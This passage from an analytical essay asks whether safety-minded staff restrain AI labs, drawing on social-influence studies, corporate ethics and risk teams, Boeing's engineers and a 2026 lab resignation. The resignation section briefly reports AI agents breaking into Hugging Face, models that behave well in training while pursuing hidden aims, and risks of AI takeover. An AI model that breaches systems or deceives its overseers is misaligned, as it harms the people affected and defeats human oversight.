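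March's model also leaves out conflicts of interest. It has no costs or rival companies, so the code's only errors are mistaken beliefs. A lab's executives might agree with their safety staff about a danger and release the model anyway because a competitor is about to release its own. Slower socialization would not change that decision, since nobody has a false belief to correct.

### How a minority wins

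A minority with no special standing may have some influence if it is persistent. In 1969 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues ran what they called a test of colour perception. The 172 participants were all women, according to tutor2u's study notes, and they named aloud the colours of 36 slides, all of which were shades of blue. *Moscovici et al. (1969) Influence of a Consistent Minority*, another summary for students, explains that two people in each group of six were secretly working for the experimenters. When those two called every slide green, 8.42% of the other participants' answers were green as well. When they said green 24 times and blue 12 times, 1.25% of the others' answers were green.

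Moscovici came to regard consistency as the most important part of a minority's behaviour, according to Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*. People were apparently not just being polite, since Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) report that the original minority had influenced their private responses as well as their public ones. But more than nine in ten answers were still "blue", even though the minority made up a third of each group and nobody had anything to lose by agreeing with it. The consistent minority was also wrong, so although persistence may help a safety hire persuade colleagues, it isn't evidence that the hire is right.

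Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied minorities that overturn a convention completely. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, random pairs within a group saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, and they varied the confederates' share of the group.

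In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other members adopted it, including all of them where the share was 31%. The largest minority to fail was 21% of its group. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

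Such a small difference can matter because people choose the name that would have earned them the most in recent encounters. Participants behaved roughly as if they remembered their last 9 to 13 encounters. Suppose someone remembers 12 and only the confederates use the new name so far. If confederates are 15% of the group, the chance that most of those encounters involved the new name is about 0.07%. At 25%, it is about 1.4%, or some twenty times as high. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, but when the minority is small, the few who switch meet so many people using the old name that they switch back.

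Centola and colleagues think organizations may work similarly, because they have clear boundaries and colleagues reward each other for coordinating. They note that earlier studies of women in corporate leadership suggested a threshold of about 30%. But they warn that the 25% figure is not universal, and their theory assumes that members of the minority have the same power and resources as everyone else.

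At a company with a hierarchy, a chief executive can overrule any number of employees, even a large group who have signed a letter. Any name for a face works as long as everybody uses it, but a lab that delays a release may lose revenue and customers to its rivals. The confederates also never changed their minds (in March's terms, their p1 was zero), whereas real employees can get tired or be persuaded.

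A tipping point is more plausible for habits that colleagues settle among themselves, such as whether people in a project meeting mention a worrying test result. Group size also matters. Three safety-motivated hires make up a quarter of a team of 12, but 50 would be only 2.5% of a company of 2,000. Hires concentrated in a few teams might change how those teams behave without noticeably affecting the company's strategy.

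### Pressing a cause from inside

Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully's *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995) describes employees who have to keep up this sort of pressure for years. It calls them "tempered radicals", people who are committed to their organization and also to a cause that may be at odds with its culture. CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism*, a short briefing on the idea, describes their course as one between conformity and marginalization. Many safety-motivated hires fit the description. They want the lab to do well, often because they think its competitors would be worse, but they also think what it is building could be disastrous.

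Meyerson and Scully recommend small wins, which are limited changes that an employee can achieve without a confrontation and that show what the organization will tolerate. They also recommend keeping up ties with people outside the organization who share the cause. They warn that people who put off their radical aims until they have more power may by then have spent years behaving like everyone else. Their paper draws on interviews, conversations and personal reflections, so it is a good guide to how such people see their situation. It can't show how often they succeed, or whether a different approach would have achieved more.

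Tempered radicals still have to get the attention of whoever makes the decisions. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford called this "issue selling" in a 1993 theoretical paper. Top managers have time for only a few of the issues their staff could raise, so employees compete for their attention. A seller has to choose how to present an issue, whom to bring in as allies, and whether to raise it in public or in private. Sellers often present an issue as a matter of the company's performance, because a manager who can't easily act on a moral objection may have the authority and budget to act on a warning about losing customers.

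Translating a safety concern into a business case can change what a lab does. Suppose a researcher fears that a model will learn to deceive the people overseeing it, and tells the head of product that customers won't pay for a model that lies to them. The lab agrees and funds a project to reduce the lies that customers notice. But the researcher was more worried about deception that nobody would notice, which the business case doesn't cover. And if a rival releases a less honest but more capable model and customers prefer it, the same reasoning favours moving the project's staff to other work.

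Translation can also affect the speaker. In the 1980s the scholar Carol Cohn spent a year among American nuclear strategists and learned to talk as they did. They treated her as ignorant when she used ordinary language and took her seriously once she was fluent in their vocabulary, but she found she could no longer express her own concerns in it. Its nearest equivalent to "peace" was "strategic stability". This is one person's account, though the debaters who came to believe their assigned side suggest how such a change might happen. A safety researcher who spends years describing catastrophe as a threat to the company's reputation may start to weigh it as a reputational risk.

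However, business language isn't always more persuasive than moral language. In research published in 2019, David Mayer, Ashford and two colleagues found that moral arguments could persuade managers when employees tied the issue to the organization's own values or mission. Frontier labs have published missions that mention safety, so their employees are unusually well placed to argue this way. They can quote the company's founding promises to its executives and ask how a particular decision fits them. How well that works depends on whether those executives would be embarrassed by a decision that doesn't fit.

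## Do ethics, compliance and risk staff restrain the companies that employ them?

Fear of embarrassment doesn't reliably restrain companies, so many also employ people whose job is to restrain them. Banks have risk officers, large employers have staff who handle discrimination law, and aircraft makers have engineers who check their own company's designs for the regulator. These jobs are older than AI safety jobs, and some are common enough for researchers to compare hundreds of employers. AI safety staff most resemble the ethics staff that big technology companies began hiring in the late 2010s. Most of these ethics staff work on problems such as racial bias and privacy rather than catastrophic risks, but like AI safety staff, they depend on colleagues who want to release products.

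### Ethics staff at technology companies

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most led teams and had ethics somewhere in their job description. Nearly all said that their jobs existed because of outside pressure, which had grown after scandals over privacy, racial bias and military technology. One had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for rejecting customers. But the companies rewarded employees for revenue, launches and clicks, and an ethics process that slowed a product without adding obvious value had little chance of being used. One research leader said that "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to."

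Metcalf and his co-authors (2019) traced much of the difficulty to three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that talented engineers can judge the ethics of their own products, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market rewards the best solutions. Ethics staff who want engineers to cooperate often offer checklists and software tools, which fit those beliefs. An engineer can complete a checklist without asking whether the product should exist. In *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf (2020) added that the industry is good at solutions that work at scale, whereas ethical harms depend on particular circumstances. Metcalf and his co-authors had warned in 2019 that the industry might absorb ethics in this way, but thought it too early to tell. They also noted that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so some successes may have gone unseen.

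*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organizations. It excluded pure researchers in favor of people whose work directly affected products. Eleven of the 26 did responsible AI work in their own time, on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Most said that their organizations acted only under outside pressure, chiefly bad press. Some therefore asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go into use.

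For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of the others refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Most of the interviewees were current or former ethics staff. They met little open hostility, but teams that agreed with them in principle often said there was no time before the launch. Product managers controlled the timetable and much of the money, and they often consulted ethics staff only after a model had been trained, when a serious change would be expensive.

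Company targets made matters worse. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its AI products alone than by slowing them down. He never saw strong enough evidence. The burden of proof was on the people who wanted a change, so the company carried on by default. It also reorganized its teams so often that the intern had three bosses in three months, and each reorganization broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on.

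The methods that helped depended mostly on individuals. Ethics staff had more success when a team consulted them at the design stage, when they knew who had influence in the team, or when they presented a problem as a flaw in the product. One said she very rarely used words like "fairness" or "ethics". These methods changed some products, but inconsistently, because one manager might fix a problem that another would ignore. A director told Ali that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

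Without a formal process, the person who raised a problem bore the risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find problems close to a launch and would have had no protection if he reported them. Ali and her co-authors found that people from marginalized groups often felt this pressure more, partly because their own experience of discrimination made it harder to stay silent. Some of the people Rakova's team interviewed in late 2019 had left their organizations by October 2020.

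All three studies show how ethics staff saw their situation, but none measured whether products did less harm. The refusals also make it hard to know how typical these staff were, since those with the most to complain about may have been either eager to talk or too afraid to.

### Google, Twitter and Microsoft

Many of Ali's interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's case as a warning. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and in late 2020 managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for staying. In December, Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but she said the company had fired her. In February 2021, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper still came out the following month, but Google's actions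 probably made other employees more careful about what they wrote.

Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, later led Twitter's machine learning ethics team. After users complained that Twitter's photo-cropping software preferred white faces to Black ones, the team tested it in 2021, found that it favoured white people and women, and published the results. Its findings led Twitter to largely stop cropping photographs automatically. In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off about half of its staff, including almost all of the ethics team.

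Microsoft laid off its entire ethics and society team in early 2023, during cuts of 10,000 jobs, as Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules and principles, but current and former employees said no dedicated team remained to make sure product designs followed the principles. Someone who checked only whether Microsoft had a responsible AI office would have missed this change.

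When Twitter and Microsoft each closed an ethics team, they were also laying off thousands of people in unrelated jobs, so neither closure is good evidence of retaliation. Both closures do show that executives can end a team without a protected budget once they no longer want to pay for it.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Companies kept hiring ethics staff despite the closures. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2023) had already identified seven occupations in the field from 79 job postings and 14 interviews. The skills employers wanted from managers and directors included building relationships and dealing with stakeholders, which suggests employers expected them to persuade as well as decide.

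*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts tested products for bias when they had the chance, often after a public incident. In studies from 2023 onwards, more companies had specialists, regular tests and oversight committees, and some included good documentation in employees' performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies, from both periods, found that companies often gave responsible AI work lower priority than building and releasing AI. Teams remained short of people and time, and some practitioners feared that their work was turning into box-ticking.

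Five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft, which might have inclined them to see progress, though they reported the complaints at length. A bigger limitation is that the studies relied mainly on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore much stronger evidence that companies have added ethics staff and procedures than that their products have improved. Researchers have also tended to look for obstacles. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) deliberately looked at successes instead, whereas *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes AI ethics teams' mandate and decision-making power as precarious.

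Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, interviewed 22 people who promoted responsible AI inside technology organizations, 16 of them at the company that employed two of the researchers. Only eight had the work in their official job descriptions. They had become skilled at persuasion, and the researchers counted 14 strategies, from finding a frightening example to avoiding the phrase "responsible AI". Many also described exhaustion, including one who repeatedly asked for resources and kept "getting shut down over and over again". Another had decided to work mostly with colleagues who already cared, which saves energy but leaves the least willing teams alone.

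One of their strategies shows how easily people can overestimate the influence of ethics staff. An advocate told a product team that its earlier decision not to run AI on confidential emails was a responsible AI measure, because it protected privacy. This may well have made the team more receptive to the next request. But the team had made that decision without the advocate, so a company that listed it as an achievement of its responsible AI programme would overstate the programme's influence.

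### Ethicists and social scientists inside laboratories

Some scholars have tried to influence research before there is any product to review. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed Socio-Technical Integration Research, a method in which a social scientist or philosopher joins a laboratory, typically for about 12 weeks. The visitor meets regularly with a researcher, and they discuss what decision the researcher is facing, what considerations bear on it, what the alternatives are, and what might result from each. The visitor asks questions and doesn't give instructions.

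From 2009, Fisher's project sent doctoral students into about 20 laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia. Fisher had earlier tried the approach in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado, where he and the laboratory's director reported that the conversations led to changes in materials and safety practices. The researchers could make these changes themselves without giving up much, and a safer material could also be scientifically interesting. The method was much less suited to asking whether a project should go ahead, which funders and laboratory directors usually decided. The people who asked the questions also did much of the evaluation, so their reports may be somewhat generous.

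In 2006 the US National Science Foundation began funding SynBERC, a research centre for synthetic biology, the design of organisms with new functions. Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, helped to lead one of its four divisions, called Human Practices. He hoped that biologists and scholars of society would shape the research together, including its approach to the risk of misuse. In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett describe biologists who were mostly indifferent to this plan and expected the division to deal with public concerns for them. By 2011 Rabinow no longer led the division.

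Rabinow's division officially sat alongside SynBERC's scientific ones, but biologists could run experiments, publish and win promotion without its help. Fisher's visitors asked for less, and the researchers they worked with had agreed to take part. Rabinow and Bennett were parties to the dispute, and the biologists would no doubt describe it differently. Some thought the division had produced too little they could use. Even so, the comparison suggests that an embedded critic can improve decisions a researcher is willing to reconsider, but has little influence over a project's aims unless its leaders need the critic's agreement.

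### Offices that satisfy a law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained in 1992 why organizations create offices that may change little. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate, but it doesn't spell out everything they must do to comply. An employer can't easily prove that it treats people fairly, but it can point to an equal opportunity office, a written policy and a grievance procedure. Edelman used a survey of 346 organizations to study how such structures spread. Once enough employers have them, people come to expect them of any responsible employer. In later work, Edelman found that judges had begun to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped set the standard courts applied to them.

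Managers can engage in symbolic compliance in good faith, believing that the office solves the problem. An office that began as a symbol can also become more than that. Edelman pointed out that its staff may take its purpose seriously and build support for that purpose inside the organization, which is roughly what many safety-motivated hires hope to do.

Ali and colleagues draw a related distinction between two ways a company's policy can fail. The company may ignore the policy, or it may follow it faithfully but barely advance its stated aim. Outsiders are more likely to miss the second kind of failure, because everyone has done what they promised. A lab could run every test in its safety framework and still release a dangerous model if the tests didn't cover the danger.

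In a 2006 study, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested which diversity measures changed the shares of white women, Black women and Black men in management. They used the counts of employees by race, sex and type of job that 708 private workplaces had reported to the federal government between 1971 and 2002, and surveyed the workplaces to find out when each had adopted particular measures.

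Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' appraisals had the least effect. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains came where an employer had made somebody responsible for progress, through an affirmative action plan, a diversity committee or dedicated staff. The other measures also worked better in those workplaces. The measures were not randomly assigned, and an employer might appoint diversity staff just as its executives start to care about diversity. But because the researchers followed the same workplaces over three decades, permanent differences between employers can't explain the results.

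Dedicated staff were among the more effective measures in this study, although Edelman's theory might lead one to expect them to be among the more symbolic. One likely reason is that a diversity committee can count the managers every year and ask a department why its numbers haven't changed. An AI safety team can count the tests it has run but not the catastrophes it has prevented, so it is much harder to hold anyone responsible for the result.

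### Risk officers at banks

Banks are a useful test because they can measure some of their failures in money. In a 2013 study, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was one of its five best-paid executives, and earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had members with experience in finance. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with higher scores went on to have less exposure to rare but very large losses (tail risk). Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

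In 2017, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin published a study of 157 large US banks over the same years and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more new, complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. Metcalf and colleagues cite this study when they warn that ethics procedures can backfire.

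Pernell and her co-authors offered two explanations. Many risk officers saw their job as getting the highest return for a given amount of risk, and the new derivatives seemed to help. Traders may also have watched their own behaviour less closely once they knew an expert was responsible for risk. The researchers called this organizational licensing, after moral licensing, the psychological term for people's tendency to feel freer to misbehave after doing something good.

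Competent risk management can make a bank more dangerous. Suppose a bank limits itself to 100 units of risk, and each loan portfolio it holds uses 10 units and earns $2 million a year. It can hold ten portfolios and earn $20 million. The bank then starts buying a derivative that costs $0.5 million a year per portfolio and halves each portfolio's measured risk to 5 units. It can now hold 20 portfolios that each earn $1.5 million, for a total of $30 million. Its measured risk is still 100 units, so the risk officer has done the job well. But if the derivatives fail in a crisis, the bank has 200 units of risk, twice its limit.

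Both studies can be right because they compared different things. Pernell and colleagues looked at what happened when a bank created a risk officer post, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how much standing the post and the risk committee had. A bank that appoints a risk officer whom its traders ignore would get the licensing effect without much restraint. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a bank can hold more derivatives without having more tail risk if it uses them to hedge.

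Neither study establishes causation. Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers and also make safer loans, while a bank that plans to expand into derivatives may first appoint a risk officer to reassure regulators. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce the first problem, but no such method eliminates it. Still, the results are a reason to examine a risk officer's rank, pay and access to the board before concluding that the appointment made a bank safer.

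The licensing effect would be a serious problem if it also occurred at AI labs. Engineers who know that a safety team will test a model might check it less themselves, and an executive might approve a riskier project because a respected researcher is overseeing it. A lab could then become less careful after hiring safety staff, even if all of them did good work. Pernell and colleagues inferred the effect from patterns across banks and did not observe it in traders' behaviour, so whether hiring such staff has this effect still needs to be checked.

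### Boeing's safety engineers

Some Boeing engineers had more authority than most ethics staff have. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't inspect every part of a new aircraft itself, so it authorizes employees of the manufacturer to approve some of the work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually and deal with them directly, but under the system Boeing used from 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them, decided on their promotions and needed their approvals on time.

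In 2016 Boeing surveyed these employees about undue pressure, meaning pressure that could interfere with their work for the regulator. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey became public through the congressional investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

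The House transportation committee's 2020 final report describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the software, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the engineers authorized to act for the FAA knew about the finding but didn't report it to the agency. The survey can't show that pressure kept them quiet, since they may have thought the company had dealt with the problem. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts when Boeing objected, so returning the engineers' work to the FAA might not have been enough.

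In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in who fills these roles and forbade managers to interfere with the work. Boeing also changed its reporting lines. An expert panel convened at Congress's request reported in February 2024 that the new structure made interference harder but still left opportunities for retaliation. Several years of intense scrutiny had given Boeing's managers strong reason to fix the problem, yet part of it remained, which suggests that it is difficult to protect employees from the company that decides their careers.

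### What makes a role more than decorative

The most useful power these staff can have is a required role in the company's decisions. A few of Ali's interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project, and a committee had to approve any use the assessment found sensitive. These interviewees thought the process caught problems that informal persuasion would have missed. An advocate interviewed by Duran described a similar committee, which could block the release of a product that didn't meet a minimum standard. Its existence also made persuasion easier. Another advocate preferred to apply the company's policy gently before applying it forcefully.

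The timing of that decision matters as much as the power to refuse. A review at the design stage can change what a team builds, but a refusal just before launch means throwing away finished work, and few committees will do that often. Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews wanted employees, committees and board members to be able to veto an AI system, with nobody able to overrule them. The workshop offered no evidence about how such vetoes work in practice. A committee that uses its veto too freely might encourage teams to describe their projects in ways that avoid review. The formal powers of safety staff at AI labs raise the same difficulties.

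Employees with authority need some protection from the people whose work they judge. Boeing's engineers could withhold an approval, but they depended on Boeing for their next job. High pay and rank may help, as they seem to have done for risk officers, but they can also give a person more to lose by objecting. It matters more who can dismiss these employees, who sets their pay, and whether they can take a concern to the board or a regulator without asking their manager. A separate budget would also have helped the ethics teams at Microsoft and Twitter, though a new owner may be free to change any internal rule.

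Staff also need a measure of their results that they don't control. A team that reports how many employees it has trained can look successful even if the training does little. Because workplaces had to file figures that the trainers had no part in producing, Kalev and colleagues could show that training had little effect. An AI lab might similarly track how often outside testers find a dangerous capability that its own staff missed, or how often a model causes an incident that the safety staff had judged unlikely. Neither measure would help much in judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

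Law can give ethics staff some of the support that companies won't give voluntarily. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often used existing or expected regulation to win support from executives, especially at companies with established legal and compliance departments. But some studies in their review covered finance, human resources and healthcare, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already applied, and organizations there often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. A law that requires companies to have a responsible officer will probably get one appointed, but to change what companies do, it must also specify what the officer can stop and let someone outside the company check the results.

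## Do safety staff keep their views after joining a frontier lab?

The power to stop a release does little good if the person who holds it no longer thinks the model could be dangerous. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that has happened, because lab employees seldom say in public how likely they think a catastrophe is. Several did so in September 2026, within a day or so of a colleague's resignation.

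### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous quantity of text. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that while he was still at school he came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how a rogue AI could threaten human existence. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher".

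He announced on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September that he had left Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) also gives late Tuesday, as does the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, which reproduces some of the posts with their date. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says it was Monday.

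Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and keeps improving itself. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes at length his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private.

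In interviews he was milder about Anthropic. He told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and that he didn't think it was cutting corners on safety (Gonzales 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*), but he feared that competition would force it to do so later.

He knew Anthropic much less well than the other company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he said he had been there for four months, but paddo found other accounts that put it at six weeks or about two months. He was not on a safety team. He said he spent the end of his time at Anthropic trying to "automate" himself, which means he was helping to bring about the self-improving AI he feared. If he took the work hoping to make AI safer, he is an example of absorption without value drift, but his public statements don't settle whether that was his motive.

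### The colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Safety staff are better represented in the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

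Hubinger and Marks confirmed what Coxon had said about people's beliefs. They did not endorse his charge that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and Hubinger said the company was trying its best. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but never called it fake. So the three may have disagreed less about the facts than about whether a worried person should stay.

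Hubinger's case is the most useful because he published his concerns before joining Anthropic in 2023. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper which he led, describes how a model might behave well in training while pursuing aims of its own. After more than three years at the company, he still doesn't think the danger is remote. His estimate of the risk may have changed, but it hasn't fallen as far as simple value drift would predict.

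Three people who chose to reply can't represent a whole workforce, though. A colleague who thought the danger overblown had little reason to reply and might have looked complacent for doing so. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were afraid of what AI might do, so a newcomer who conforms at Anthropic will say that AI is frightening. Continued fear among its staff therefore doesn't show that they have resisted socialization. Such fear would be better evidence at a lab where most colleagues are relaxed, which is how Coxon described OpenAI. The contrast he drew between the two companies could come from how each changes its staff or from who applies to each.

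Marks's remark about seniority has the same difficulty. Anthropic's most senior people include its founders, who are there partly because they were afraid, and senior staff see more of what unreleased models can do. They might therefore not be the least afraid, even if years inside a lab dull people's fear.

Safety staff can keep their views without acting on them at work. When Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people there to let their values govern their actions (Briefly, *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*).

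### The reaction outside and at the top

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, by paddo's count. Lichtenberg compares it with two earlier resignation posts that made a similar complaint and drew about 6 million and 1 million views. He suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive to it, and warns that false claims can spread the same way as true ones.

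The political reaction was wider than after earlier warnings from lab staff and included lawmakers who don't often press hard on AI, as Rozen reported for Reuters. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, although he had already been drafting one.

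Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on 13 September that his agreement with Coxon far outweighed any disagreement, according to paddo. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a day earlier, also raised Coxon's concerns about AI that improves itself and the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Paddo contrasts Coxon's view that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable with Amodei's statement that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That fairly describes the first five days, but it was too early to judge anything that takes a company longer to decide.

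On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. He came voluntarily at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, and that AI now wrote most of the labs' code and "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that two other former lab employees testified under subpoena. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, said that the labs were already poor at noticing misaligned models and would get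 worse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was.

Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo show that people can leave a lab very frightened, but we can't infer from their cases what happens to the average employee, because their fears are part of why they left.

### The argument for building it anyway

Marks gave two reasons why companies keep building something their own staff think could kill everyone. One was commercial pressure. The other was fear of less responsible competitors, which is also how Coxon explained Anthropic's behaviour. Set out in full, the second reason needs four claims:

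1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not this lab does.
2. Whoever leads will have unusual influence over how safely it happens.
3. This lab is more careful than the one that would lead in its place.
4. Taking part does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

Someone can accept all four claims and still think the danger is high. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab leads and 10% if a careful one does. The risk is then 20% if the careful lab stays out, and 15% if it takes part and has an even chance of leading. Its staff can believe both that they are building something with a 15% chance of ending in disaster and that they are making the world safer. But if the lab's entry makes every lab hurry, and this adds 6 percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the total is 21% and the careful lab would have done better to stay out. These figures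 are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the arithmetic shows that most of the dispute is about the fourth claim, which people who use the argument tend to mention least.

Anthropic's representatives have defended a national version of this argument in Congress. Co-founder Jack Clark told a House committee that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient" and that America also had to get safety right (Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*). Chhabra (2025), who runs the company's national security policy, told a Senate committee that decisions made now would determine whether democracies or authoritarian states built these systems. Defenders can also say that the argument does not commit a lab to racing for ever. A lab that races only because others would race should want rules that bind everyone. Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting of advanced models,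 and Anthropic has argued that developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate, according to Gonzales.

Coxon accepted much of this. He agreed with the third claim about the rival he knew, that Anthropic was more responsible than OpenAI. He rejected the idea that a private company may make such a decision for everyone else, and he doubted that the race was as unavoidable as people inside it assumed. He described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. He suggested instead that Anthropic and OpenAI first agree on limits to self-improving AI, with international agreements to follow.

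The argument's history is another reason for caution. OpenAI's founders made it about Google, Anthropic's staff make it about OpenAI, and Clark and Chhabra make it about China. Each of these rivals may be less careful, but not every lab can be the most careful one. Some people who relied on the third claim must therefore have been wrong, and they presumably found it as convincing as the others did.

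Observers disagree about how to judge those who accept the argument. The Next Web attributes their position to a trap in which nobody thinks they can stop alone, not to hypocrisy. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than his resignation. Newport's title implies that admitting a danger does not excuse someone who continues to create it.

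### Pay and equity

People who find the argument convincing usually have a financial stake in it. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff receive no equity until they have worked there for six months, and that he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which he criticized more harshly, so his warning went against his remaining financial interest.

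The sums are large even by the standards of the technology industry. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Chhabra's testimony cited a newspaper headline that valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025. A year later Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. At a $2 trillion valuation, a stake in Anthropic worth $500,000 in September 2025 would have been worth almost $5.5 million a year later, ignoring any new shares issued in between.

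It is unclear whether such sums change what people believe. The form of payment made no clear difference in the experiments with negotiating agents, but those payments were tiny by comparison. Money may also keep people in their jobs without changing their minds. A researcher who has come to share Coxon's opinion but has $5 million vesting over the next two years can stay and keep quiet.

### Telling a reason from a rationalization

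An argument for staying at a lab can be both convenient and correct, so a person's equity doesn't refute it. A better approach is to look for situations where someone who stays because of the argument would act differently from someone who is rationalizing.

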